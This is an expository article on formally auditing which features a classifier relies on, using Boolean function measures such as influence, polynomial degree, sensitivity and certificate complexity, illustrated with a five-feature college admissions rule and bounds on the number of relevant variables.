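# Formal auditing of which features a classifier depends on, using complexity measures of Boolean functions

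## What it means for a classifier to depend on a feature

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that takes the description of a case and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The description is made up of separate facts, called features. People responsible for a classifier often need to know whether its decisions depend on a particular feature. For example, a university may want proof that its admissions software ignores the wealth of an applicant's home town. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in X-ray images and may have learned to respond to pen marks on the film.

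When every feature is a yes/no fact and the decision is also yes or no, the classifier is a Boolean function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n zeros and ones, where n is the number of features. Mathematicians have a well-developed theory of how such functions can depend on their inputs. An auditor can use it to give the question "does the program use this feature?" an exact meaning and, in many cases, a provable answer.

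### An admissions classifier

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, work with a small classifier for college admission. It has five features:

- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam
- F: the applicant is applying for the first time
- G: the applicant has a high grade point average (GPA)
- W: the applicant has work experience
- R: the applicant comes from a rich hometown

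The classifier admits applicants who passed the exam and who also meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, they have a high GPA, they have work experience, or they come from a rich hometown. As a formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R).

Each of the five features is 1 for yes or 0 for no, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible applicants. The classifier rejects all 16 who failed the exam. It admits 15 of the 16 who passed, rejecting only the first-time applicant who has a low GPA and no work experience and is not from a rich hometown.

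R is the feature under audit. Darwiche and Hirth treat it as a protected feature, one that decisions should not be based on, and call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it.

### Relevant features and witness pairs

A feature is relevant if there is at least one input where changing that feature alone changes the decision. Two inputs that differ only in the audited feature and receive different decisions form a witness pair, and a single witness pair proves that the feature is relevant. (Yadav and colleagues use the name "responsive pair" for the same thing.)

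The admissions classifier has exactly one witness pair for R. Both applicants in it have E = 1, F = 1, G = 0 and W = 0, and the classifier rejects the one with R = 0 and admits the one with R = 1. In every other pair that differs only in R, both applicants get the same decision. The classifier rejects both if E = 0, and admits both if E = 1 and they have applied before, have a high GPA or have worked. So R changes the decision for one of the sixteen combinations of the other four features, which is enough to make it relevant.

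The definition concerns only the function itself, so a feature can be correlated with the decisions, or appear in the written rule, without being relevant. Darwiche and Hirth also describe a classifier without the hometown condition, E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W). If applicants from rich hometowns had high grades more often, this classifier would admit them more often, but R would still not be relevant to it, because changing only an applicant's hometown would never change the decision. Similarly, the formula (E ∧ R) ∨ (E ∧ ¬R) mentions R twice, but R is not relevant because the formula gives the same decisions as E alone.

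### Influence and juntas

A feature is either relevant or not, whereas its influence measures how often it matters. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, introduces influence through elections. A voter's influence is the probability that their vote changes the result when everybody votes at random. Similarly, a feature's influence on a classifier is the probability that flipping the feature changes the decision on a random input. Unless otherwise stated, "random" means uniform, with every input equally likely. Influence is then the share of pairs that are witness pairs, and a feature is relevant exactly when its influence is above zero.

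Each feature of the admissions classifier has 16 pairs, one for each setting of the other four features.

| Feature | Flipping it changes the decision when | Witness pairs | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | the other features are anything except F = 1, G = W = R = 0 | 15 of 16 | 15/16 |
| F | E = 1, G = W = R = 0 | 1 of 16 | 1/16 |
| G | E = 1, F = 1, W = R = 0 | 1 of 16 | 1/16 |
| W | E = 1, F = 1, G = R = 0 | 1 of 16 | 1/16 |
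| R | E = 1, F = 1, G = W = 0 | 1 of 16 | 1/16 |

The low figures for F, G, W and R come from the "or" in the bracket. A condition in a list joined by "or" makes a difference only when all the others fail. O'Donnell shows that in a plain "or" of n features, each feature matters at just two inputs, so its influence is 2^(1−n). With 30 features, that is about one in 537 million. Every feature of such a function is relevant, but an auditor could try millions of random inputs without seeing any of them matter.

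Assuming uniform inputs is a convention, and real applicants are not uniformly distributed. O'Donnell acknowledges that the assumption is somewhat unrealistic for voters but says it gives a fair basis for comparing voting rules. In an audit, the choice of distribution can change a feature's influence considerably. Suppose that a tenth of a college's actual applicants passed the exam, are applying for the first time, and have neither a high GPA nor work experience. The influence of R over the college's applicants is then 1/10. If the college never receives such an applicant, the influence is zero, although R is still a relevant feature of the classifier.

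A classifier may receive many features and use few of them. A k-junta is a function with at most k relevant features. The admissions classifier is a 5-junta. The version without the hometown condition is a 4-junta, even if the software still passes in R as a fifth input.

### The polynomial and its degree

Any Boolean function can also take the form of a polynomial, and the polynomial makes dependence visible as algebra. With features that equal 0 or 1, multiplication does the work of "and", and 1 − x does the work of "not". The admissions classifier admits everybody who passed the exam, minus the one passing applicant whom it rejects:

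E − E·F·(1−G)(1−W)(1−R).

If E = 0, both terms vanish and the value is 0. If E = 1, the value is 1 unless F = 1 and G = W = R = 0, when the product also equals 1 and cancels the first term. Multiplied out, the polynomial has nine terms:

E − EF + EFG + EFW + EFR − EFGW − EFGR − EFWR + EFGWR.

The polynomial is multilinear, meaning that no feature is raised to a power above 1. Higher powers are unnecessary because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

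O'Donnell shows that every function on yes/no inputs can be written as exactly one multilinear polynomial. Each input has a product that equals 1 at that input and 0 at all others. For the rejected applicant above, this product is E·F·(1−G)(1−W)(1−R). Adding up the products for the inputs where the function equals 1 gives the polynomial. O'Donnell mostly codes the two values of a feature as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the coefficients but not the degree.

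Because the polynomial is unique, a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in the polynomial after all cancellations. To see why, collect the terms that contain R and write the polynomial as R·A + B, where neither A nor B contains R. Changing R from 0 to 1 changes the value by A. For the admissions classifier

A = E·F·(1−G)(1−W),

which equals 1 when E = F = 1 and G = W = 0, and 0 everywhere else. That is the witness pair again, now as a formula. If A were zero for every applicant, R would drop out of the polynomial altogether.

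The degree of a function is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term of this polynomial. The admissions classifier has degree 5, because of the term EFGWR. Its companion, E − E·F·(1−G)(1−W), has degree 4. Only relevant features appear in the polynomial, so the degree is at most the number of relevant features, but it can be smaller. For example, a rule that uses GPA for first-time applicants and work experience for everybody else has the polynomial F·G + (1−F)·W, with three relevant features and degree 2.

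That rule is a small decision tree that reads one feature and uses its value to determine which feature to read next. Bun (2022) proves in *Spectral Concentration and Learning* that a tree that reads at most d features on any input has degree at most d, however many features appear in the whole tree. Other complexity measures, such as sensitivity and certificate complexity, count features at a single input.

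### Why non-reliance is harder to prove

An auditor can prove that a classifier relies on R with two queries, one for each member of a witness pair. Finding the pair may take a long search, but once someone has found it, anyone with access to the classifier can confirm the result by repeating the two queries, and no further evidence can overturn it.

The opposite claim, that the classifier does not rely on R, is a claim about every pair. An auditor who knows nothing about the model beyond its answers can prove it only by trying every input, as an adversary argument shows. Suppose that all the answers so far fit a rule that ignores R, and that the auditor stops with at least one input untried. A second rule that differs from the first only at one untried input also fits every answer, but it relies on R, because it gives that input and its partner different decisions.

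The two admissions classifiers, for example, disagree on only one of the 32 applicants, the one with E = F = R = 1 and G = W = 0. An auditor could query a classifier on the other 31 and still not know which of the two it was.

With n features there are 2^(n−1) pairs to check. Five features require 16 pairs, or 32 queries. Thirty features require more than a billion queries, and 100 features require more than any computer could finish. O'Donnell observes that the same is true of testing for linearity, where certainty takes all 2^n queries and anyone who uses fewer has to accept an approximate answer.

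Yadav and colleagues define this kind of approximate answer. Their auditor must detect reliance with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the share of witness pairs is above a threshold ε, and must never report reliance when there is none. The definition sets no requirement for shares between zero and ε. An auditor that queries random pairs meets this standard after roughly (1/ε)·log(1/δ) pairs, regardless of the number of features. For example, it needs about 300 pairs to detect, with 95 per cent confidence, a feature that matters in at least 1 per cent of pairs. Random querying works poorly for features that rarely matter. In the admissions classifier, detecting reliance on R with 95 per cent confidence takes 47 random pairs, while a complete check takes 16.

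### How structural knowledge helps

The adversary argument assumes that any rule could have produced the answers. An auditor often knows more than that, and it is especially useful to know that the rule has low degree. Changing a rule at one input adds or subtracts a product that equals 1 at that input and 0 everywhere else. When expanded, this product includes a term with all n features multiplied together. If the original rule has degree below n, it has no term that can cancel this one, so the altered rule has degree n. For instance, the companion classifier has degree 4, and changing it at one input to get the admissions classifier raises the degree to 5. An auditor who already knew that the degree was at most 4 could rule out this change without querying the applicant concerned.

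A tighter bound on the degree makes it easier to rule out dependence on a feature by sampling. A lemma in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions* (Wellens, 2020) implies that every relevant feature of a function of degree d has influence at least 2^(1−d), however many features the function has. For d = 5 this minimum is 1/16, which is the exact influence of F, G, W and R. For d = 3 it is 1/4. If the classifier has degree at most 3 and R is relevant, at least a quarter of the pairs for R are witness pairs, and the chance that 20 random pairs include no witness pair is at most about 0.3 per cent.

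According to Bun, another benefit of low degree is that the whole function has a short description. A polynomial of degree 3 in 30 features has at most 4,526 coefficients, while specifying an arbitrary function of 30 features takes more than a billion values.

Unless an auditor queries every input, the bound on the degree has to come from another source, such as documents showing that the model is a decision tree of depth 3. This is because changing the decision at a single untried input would raise the degree to n.

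Auditing is also easier when the classifier is linear. Yadav and colleagues consider linear classifiers, which multiply each numerical input by a weight and compare the total with a threshold. A feature is relevant to such a classifier exactly when its weight is not zero. Suppose the model's owner answers each query with the decision and a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that would receive the opposite decision. The step from the queried input to that nearest input runs in the direction of the weights, so it changes a feature exactly when the feature's weight is not zero. One query therefore shows whether the classifier depends on the feature. This requires the owner to answer honestly, which Yadav and colleagues assume, and the model to be linear.

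### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can prove also depends on the access that the model's owner grants.

With query access, the auditor can choose any input and see the decision. The inputs can be invented applicants, so the auditor can build pairs that differ only in R. Yadav and colleagues study a version in which the auditor knows the type of model, but the model itself stays confidential and its owner answers the queries.

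With sample access, the auditor sees only decisions on inputs drawn from some population, such as last year's applications. Two records that differ only in R but have different decisions would still be a witness pair, provided the records list every feature that the classifier reads. Records that differ only in R are rare, however. If 30 features were uniformly random, the chance that two given records differed only in R would be less than one in a billion. Statistical methods can still get some information from the data. In Bun's notes, a learner estimates the coefficients of the polynomial one at a time from random labelled examples, and the number of examples needed for each coefficient depends on the desired accuracy and confidence, not on the number of features.

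With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's structure and parameters. Darwiche and Hirth use methods that translate certain classifiers, including some Bayesian networks (probability models over a graph of linked variables) and some neural networks, into logical circuits that make the same decision on every input. The auditor can then reason about all inputs together instead of trying them one by one. In the admissions classifier, passing the exam and coming from a rich hometown (R) together guarantee admission, but neither does so alone. The guarantee therefore depends on R, so the auditor can prove that R is relevant without querying the classifier.

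## Choosing the claim an audit should test

When a college says its admissions software "does not use" an applicant's hometown, it could mean that hometown never changes a decision, that it rarely does, or that it changed no decisions for last year's applicants. A classifier can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, so the auditor and the college need to agree on the exact claim before testing.

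### Exact or approximate

The exact claim is that R is not relevant, meaning it has no witness pairs. The approximate claim allows exceptions on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The admissions classifier fails the exact claim because of its one witness pair. Whether it meets an approximate claim with ε = 5 per cent depends on what the auditor measures. The influence of R is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, which is above the limit. But a rule that ignores hometown can differ from the classifier on only one member of the witness pair, which is one input in 32, or about 3 per cent, so the classifier meets the claim if the auditor measures distance to such a rule. With uniform inputs, the distance to the nearest rule that ignores a feature is always half the feature's influence.

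Approximate claims about the number of features can hide even more. The rule "admit everyone who passed the exam" uses one feature and agrees with the admissions classifier on 31 of the 32 inputs. A test with a 5 per cent tolerance could therefore report that the classifier uses only one feature, although all five are relevant.

A tolerance makes sense if the auditor wants to know which features drive most decisions, but it is a poor fit for a prohibition. At a college with 50,000 applicants, a tolerance of 1 per cent would allow 500 people's decisions to depend on their hometown. The random-pair test of Yadav and colleagues also has a tolerance, so a negative result from it never establishes the exact claim.

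### One feature or several at once

Darwiche and Hirth give an example of a classifier with three features that says yes when Z = 1 and X and Y are equal:

(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z).

At the input X = 1, Y = 0, Z = 0, the decision is no. Changing X, Y or Z alone still gives no, so an auditor who flips one feature at a time at this input finds no dependence on any of them. Changing X and Z together gives X = 0, Y = 0, Z = 1, and the decision becomes yes.

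Joint changes can also hide dependence. At X = Y = Z = 1 the decision is yes, and flipping any one of the three changes it to no, but flipping X and Y together leaves it at yes. To show that a set of s features makes no difference at an input, the auditor has to try all 2^s combinations of their values.

This matters when a classifier has more than one protected feature. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with a good GPA if they also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has a good GPA but failed the exam, and he is a man from a rich hometown. He would still be admitted if either his sex or his hometown were different, but not if both were. Separate checks of his decision for sex and for hometown would therefore both find nothing.

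Exact claims about the whole classifier avoid this problem. If no feature in a set is relevant, the auditor can change them one at a time, and the decision stays the same at every step. Separate exact results showing that sex and hometown are each irrelevant therefore also show that changing both together never changes the decision. In the three-feature example, changing X and then Z passes through X = Y = Z = 0. The second step changes the decision, so its two inputs are a witness pair for Z.

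For approximate claims, Datta, Sen and Zick define the joint influence of a set of features in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They measure it by replacing the values of all the features in the set with random ones, and suggest using it when two features, such as age and income, have little influence separately but a lot together.

### The whole model or one decision

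A rejected applicant usually wants to know about the decision in their own case, while a regulator may want to know about the classifier as a whole. Darwiche and Hirth connect these two concerns through certificates. A certificate is a set of an applicant's feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is a certificate that no longer fixes the decision if any one of its features is removed.

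Susan passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has a high GPA and no work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. The admissions classifier admits her for two sufficient reasons. One is that she passed the exam and has a high GPA, and the other is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. Susan's first reason does not contain R, so her admission does not depend on her hometown. They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one decision contains a protected feature. Susan's second reason contains R, so the classifier would make a biased decision about some other applicant, even though its decision about Susan is unbiased. Of the 32 possible decisions, only the two in the witness pair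 depend on R.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, study how hard these questions are to answer. A feature is in every sufficient reason for a decision if the other features' values don't guarantee the decision without it. For a yes/no feature, an auditor can check this by flipping the feature and querying the classifier once more. Checking whether a feature is in at least one sufficient reason is harder. There is an efficient method for decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers (where raising a feature's value never lowers the output), so an efficient method that works for all monotonic classifiers is unlikely to exist.

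A decision can depend on R without R being its main cause. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) gives the example of parity, which returns 1 when an even number of its features equal 1. Flipping any one feature reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason for a decision lists all n features.

An auditor who has the classifier's formula can also identify every decision that depends on R. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) describes an operation that takes the formula with R set to 1 and the formula with R set to 0, and joins them with "and". The new formula is true for exactly those applicants whom the classifier would admit regardless of hometown. For the admissions classifier, setting R to 1 gives E, and setting R to 0 gives E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W). Joining them gives the second, which is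 the version without the hometown condition. The new formula leaves out only one admitted applicant, the one in the witness pair.

### Features that always agree

Suppose that every applicant from a rich hometown has a high GPA and that no other applicant does. Then "decide by GPA" and "decide by hometown" give the same decision for every real applicant, although only G is relevant to the first rule and only R to the second. The admissions classifier also makes the same decisions on these applicants as a version without R and as a version without G, so the decisions on real applicants no longer determine a unique set of relevant features.

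Limiting the search for witness pairs to real applicants does not help. The only witness pair for R includes somebody with a rich hometown and a low GPA, the only one for G includes somebody with a high GPA and no rich hometown, and no real applicant fits either description. The college could truthfully say that a rule without hometown would reproduce all its decisions, and that a rule without GPA would too. But a rule that used neither could not, because two applicants with E = F = 1 and W = 0 get different decisions if one has G = R = 1 and the other has G = R = 0. If two features can each be dropped without changing the decision on any possible input, both can be dropped together, but this does not follow when the claims cover only a population.

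An auditor with sample access cannot avoid this problem. In *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) give the example of researchers who want to know which facts in patients' records determine whether the patients have a disease, but cannot make up a patient to find out. The algorithm they analyse considers every set of k features. It discards a set if two records match on all its features but have different outcomes, which proves that something outside the set matters. Any remaining set is an acceptable answer, because the aim is only to find k features from which some rule could predict the outcome with an error below ε on that population. If G and R agree in every record, the algorithm discards a set containing G only if it also discards the same set with R in place of G.

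Query access lets the auditor vary correlated features separately. Datta and colleagues describe a moving company whose hiring software receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are strongly correlated. The software approves 20 per cent of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved does not change. Randomising lifting ability instead raises hiring of women by 20 per cent. The software therefore relies on lifting ability and not on gender, which the company might be able to defend as a business necessity.

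### Impossible combinations

Some combinations of feature values cannot occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, mention medical records in which everyone who is pregnant is a woman, and a month coded as twelve yes/no features, exactly one of which equals 1. Flipping any one of the twelve gives an input with no month or two months. An auditor who accepts only possible inputs must change two of these features together or treat the month as a single feature.

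Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A sufficient reason then has to guarantee the decision only on possible inputs, so it can be shorter. In their example, a company shortlists a graduate who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. If all inputs count, the sufficient reason is that the graduate took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. If only possible inputs count, the reason can leave out probability, because it is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence. To find such reasons, an auditor can relabel every impossible input with the decision being explained and then use the ordinary algorithms.

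However, these reasons can include a feature that the classifier never uses, as *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows with an abstract example. In concrete terms, suppose a classifier accepts everybody who is not pregnant and ignores sex. Because men cannot be pregnant, being a man guarantees acceptance on every possible input, so it counts as a sufficient reason. An auditor who applied Darwiche and Hirth's test for classifier bias to this reason would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses sex. The test is valid only when the reasons hold for all inputs, including impossible ones.

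Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to discard a reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. "Not pregnant" covers all men and also the women who are not pregnant, so it replaces "is a man". This rule makes reasons harder to compute, and it gives no way to choose between two features that always agree, since their reasons cover the same people.

### Whether to query inputs that never occur

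Researchers disagree about whether to evaluate a model on unrealistic inputs, and much of the debate concerns Shapley values. These divide a model's output for one case among the features by revealing the features one at a time and averaging each one's effect on the output over all possible orders. The calculation needs values for the unrevealed features. The interventional version draws these values independently of the revealed features, which can create impossible combinations, while the observational version draws them conditional on the revealed features.

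Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gave BMI no credit, while the observational version gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

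One study found that the better choice between interventional and observational feature rankings depends on the purpose. In a test on loan data, setting applicants' features to the average, one at a time, reduced the predicted risk of default much more when the order followed the interventional ranking. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of the 40.

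Whether a classifier uses a feature is a question about the model, and the BMI result shows that the observational version can give the wrong answer to it. There are objections to the interventional version too. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for evaluating models only on inputs that satisfy the constraints of real data. Inputs spliced together from different cases generally violate those constraints. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) points out that people often cannot change one feature at a time. This is a good objection to using the results as advice for applicants, but an auditor who changes R on an invented application is only testing the model. A witness pair that includes an impossible applicant proves that the feature is relevant, but not that it affects anybody. A model can also behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real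 ones, so results on them may not hold for real cases. For example, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) found that changing a model only where data are scarce can significantly change its interventional Shapley values.

### The decision or the score

Many classifiers calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. In Gorji and Rubin's definition, the score is a probability and the decision is yes if it reaches a threshold chosen by the user. Suppose a rich hometown (R) raises every applicant's probability by 0.02 and the threshold is 0.5. If no input without R has a probability of at least 0.48 but below 0.5, then R changes no decision. Moving the threshold could make R relevant without changing the model, so a claim about decisions should specify the threshold. If R never changes the score, it is irrelevant at every threshold.

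### Matching the claim to the audit

| Claim | Access needed | Guarantee | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R changes at least one decision | Query | Proof | Find a witness pair |
| R changes no decision on any input | White-box, or queries on all 2^n inputs | Proof | Show that R drops out of the formula, or compare all 2^(n−1) pairs |
| R changes the decision in at most a share ε of pairs | Query | Statistical, at a chosen confidence | Query random pairs |
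| A set of s features does not affect one decision | Query | Proof | Query all 2^s combinations of their values |
| R is in some sufficient reason for a decision | White-box | Proof; also proves R relevant if all inputs count | Compute the sufficient reasons |
| R changes no decision on possible inputs | White-box, and a list of the constraints | Proof, if the constraints are correct | Rule out witness pairs that satisfy the constraints |
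| Some k features reproduce the decisions on a population, with error at most ε | Sample | Statistical, for that population only | Discard every set of k features that two records rule out |
| R does not affect the score | White-box, or queries that return the score | Same as for decisions | Compare scores instead of decisions |

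## Complexity measures and how many features they allow

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1994 that a classifier of low degree can have only a limited number of relevant features, and that this limit depends only on the degree. Other complexity measures give similar limits. Some count the features that matter at a single input, and another counts the features that a decision procedure has to read.

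### Sensitivity, certificates and depth

The sensitivity of a classifier at an input is the number of features that would each change the decision if flipped alone. The sensitivity of the whole classifier is the maximum over all inputs. In the admissions classifier, the maximum occurs at the rejected applicant who passed the exam, with E = F = 1 and G = W = R = 0. Flipping any one of F, G, W or R gets this applicant admitted, while flipping E makes no difference. Admitted applicants have a sensitivity of at most 2, and applicants who failed the exam have at most 1, so the sensitivity of the classifier is 4.

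Block sensitivity allows several features to be flipped together. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of features, called blocks, such that flipping all the features in any one block changes the decision at the same input. In Darwiche and Hirth's three-feature example (yes when Z = 1 and X = Y), no single flip changes the decision at X = 1, Y = 0, Z = 0, but flipping X and Z together does. Flipping Y and Z together also changes it, but the two blocks share Z, so only one counts. The sensitivity at that input is therefore 0 and the block sensitivity is 1. The admissions classifier has block sensitivity 4. It can't have 5, because each block would then contain a single feature, and there is no input at which flipping any one of the five features, including E, changes the decision.

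Every input has a smallest certificate, and certificate complexity is the size of the largest of these. A failed exam is a certificate of size 1 for rejection. Every admitted applicant has a certificate of size 2, the exam pass and one of the four other conditions. The rejected applicant who passed the exam needs a certificate of size 4, because F = 1, G = 0, W = 0 and R = 0 are all needed to guarantee rejection whatever the exam result. The largest of these sizes is 4, so the certificate complexity is 4.

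Decision tree depth is the number of features that the best procedure, reading one feature at a time, must read on its hardest input. A procedure that reads F, G, W and R first can reject the applicant above after four readings, but it also needs the exam result for many other applicants. No other order does better in the worst case, because a tree that reads at most four features on every input computes a function of degree at most 4, and the admissions classifier has degree 5. Its depth is therefore 5.

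### How the measures limit one another

A single feature is a block of size one, so sensitivity is never larger than block sensitivity. Block sensitivity is never larger than certificate complexity, because a certificate must include at least one feature from every block that changes the decision. If it included none, flipping that block would change the decision without changing any feature in the certificate. The features that a decision tree reads on an input form a certificate for that input, so certificate complexity is at most the depth. The degree is also at most the depth.

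Wellens notes that sensitivity, block sensitivity and certificate complexity are equal for monotone functions, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. The admissions classifier becomes monotone if the college records "has applied before" instead of "is applying for the first time". Swapping the two values of a feature changes none of the measures, so all three are also equal for the original classifier, where each is 4.

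The degree can be much larger than the sensitivity. Suppose a scholarship requires at least one item from each of three groups: three science courses, three language courses and three references. One item from each group certifies success, and three missing items in one group certify failure, so the certificate complexity is 3. The sensitivity is also 3. But the polynomial for each group has degree 3, and the polynomial for the whole rule is the product of these three, so the degree is 9.

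Hao Huang proved in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019) that the sensitivity of any Boolean function is at least the square root of its degree. The scholarship rule has the widest gap this allows, since its degree is 9 and its sensitivity is 3. The theorem also implies that block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity, which had been an open question for almost thirty years. The best earlier upper bound on block sensitivity was exponential in sensitivity.

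The link between degree and sensitivity comes from sorting inputs into two groups. For a function whose degree equals its number of features, n, the first group contains the accepted inputs with an even number of ones and the rejected inputs with an odd number of ones. The second contains all other inputs. If two inputs in the same group differ in exactly one feature, one has an even number of ones and the other an odd number, so their decisions must differ and they form a witness pair.

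Apart from its sign, the coefficient of the term with all n features is the number of accepted even inputs minus the number of accepted odd ones. The function has degree n, so this coefficient is not zero and the two numbers differ. This means that if one group holds the accepted even inputs and the rejected odd ones, and a second group holds the rest, one of the groups contains more than half of all inputs. Huang proved that any collection this large has a member with at least √n neighbours in the same collection, where neighbours are inputs that differ in one feature. Neighbours in the same group are classified differently, because one is even and the other is odd, so that member has sensitivity at least √n. For a function of degree d below n, the same argument gives sensitivity at least √d after choosing a term with d features and fixing all the others.

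In the admissions classifier, the groups have 15 and 17 members. The larger group contains the rejected applicant who passed the exam and the four admitted applicants who each differ from that applicant in a single feature (F, G, W or R).

In the opposite direction, Wellens proves that a function of degree d has block sensitivity at most √(2/3)·d² + 1 and depth at most √(2/3)·d³ + d. For degree 3, a separate calculation by Wellens limits block sensitivity to 6, and a six-feature function found by Kushilevitz reaches that limit. For any given input to a degree-3 classifier, therefore, at most six features can each change the decision on its own.

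### Proving the Nisan–Szegedy bound

Nisan and Szegedy proved that a Boolean function of degree d has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant features. The bound follows because every relevant feature has influence at least 2^(1−d) and the influences of all the features add up to at most d. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) summarises this proof.

For the first part, we again write the polynomial as R·A + B, where R is a relevant feature. Flipping R changes the value by A or −A, so the influence of R is the share of settings of the other features at which A is not zero. A is not the zero polynomial, because R is relevant. Its degree is at most d − 1, because multiplying it by R gives terms with at most d features.

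A nonzero polynomial of degree m is nonzero on at least a share 2^(−m) of all inputs. If we choose one of its terms with m features and give the remaining features any fixed values, the chosen term keeps its coefficient. Another term could cancel it only by containing the same m features and at least one more, which would make the degree greater than m. This leaves a nonzero polynomial in m features. Since only the zero polynomial represents the zero function, this one must be nonzero for at least one of the 2^m settings of the m features. The same holds for every choice of the fixed values, which gives the bound. With m at most d − 1, the influence of R is at least 2^(1−d).

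R in the admissions classifier, which has degree 5, meets this bound exactly, since its influence is 1/16 = 2^(1−5).

The second part is easier if the features and the decision take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. This change leaves the degree the same. If two terms of the new polynomial contain different sets of features, some feature appears in only one of them. That feature is −1 and 1 equally often, so the product of the two terms averages to zero over all inputs. The average of the squared polynomial is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients. The decision is always −1 or 1, so its square is always 1, and the squared coefficients add up to 1.

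The same calculation applies to half the change that flipping one feature causes. The terms without the feature cancel, so the average square of half the change is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the feature. Half the change is −1 or 1 at a witness pair and 0 everywhere else, so its average square is also the feature's influence. Adding up the influences of all features counts each squared coefficient once for every feature in its term, which is at most d times. The total influence is therefore at most d.

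If a function of degree d has k relevant features, their influences add up to at least k·2^(1−d) and at most d, so k is at most d·2^(d−1). At degree 3, for example, each relevant feature has influence at least 1/4 and the total is at most 3, so at most 12 features can be relevant. This also limits the decision tree depth to 12, because a decision tree never has to read an irrelevant feature. The general formula for depth gives a weaker limit of 25.

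The bound for the admissions classifier is 80, although only five features are relevant. Most of this gap comes from the second part of the proof, which uses an upper bound of 5 for the total influence, when the actual value is 19/16. An auditor who knew the total influence could multiply it by 2^(d−1) and get a bound of 19.

### Better constants and known examples

The factor d in the Nisan–Szegedy bound is unnecessary at high degrees. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, proved a limit of 6.614·2^d. Their proof adds up weights instead of influences. Each relevant feature gets the weight 2^(−m), where m is the number of features in the largest term that contains it. No weight is below 2^(−d), so if the total weight never exceeds some constant C, there are at most C·2^d relevant features.

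To find such a constant, they choose a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every term of degree d, and show that this set has at most d³ features. Each has weight 2^(−d), so their total weight is at most d³/2^d. Fixing their values lowers the degree, and the resulting functions have, on average, at least as much weight as the other features had before. The largest possible weight therefore grows by at most d³/2^d from degree d − 1 to degree d. These bounds add up to 26 over all degrees, and using the Nisan–Szegedy bound for low degrees reduces the constant to 6.614.

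Wellens lowered the constant to 4.416 in 2019 and to 4.394 in 2020 by tracking block sensitivity as well as degree. Fixing the features of one largest term reduces the block sensitivity by at least one, so the block sensitivity limits how many such steps a function can need. For monotone functions, Wellens gives a limit of 1.325·2^d.

Examples show that the number of relevant features can grow exponentially with degree. A decision tree of depth d that reads a different feature at every node has degree d and 2^d − 1 relevant features. Chiarelli and colleagues construct a function of degree d with slightly more, 3·2^(d−1) − 2. At degree 2 it has four features, S, T, X and Y. If S and T are equal, the decision is yes exactly when X equals S. If they differ, it is yes exactly when Y equals S. Replacing X and Y with two separate copies of the function raises the degree by one and the number of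 features from 4 to 10. Repeating the step gives 22 features, then 46.

The table gives the limits, rounded down, for degrees 1 to 10. The last column gives the number of relevant features in the largest of these examples.

| Degree d | Nisan–Szegedy: d·2^(d−1) | Chiarelli and colleagues: 6.614·2^d | Wellens: 4.394·2^d | Monotone functions only: 1.325·2^d | Example: 3·2^(d−1) − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
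| 1 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 52 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 32 | 105 | 70 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 80 | 211 | 140 | 42 | 46 |
| 6 | 192 | 423 | 281 | 84 | 94 |
| 7 | 448 | 846 | 562 | 169 | 190 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 1,693 | 1,124 | 339 | 382 |
| 9 | 2,304 | 3,386 | 2,249 | 678 | 766 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 6,772 | 4,499 | 1,356 | 1,534 |

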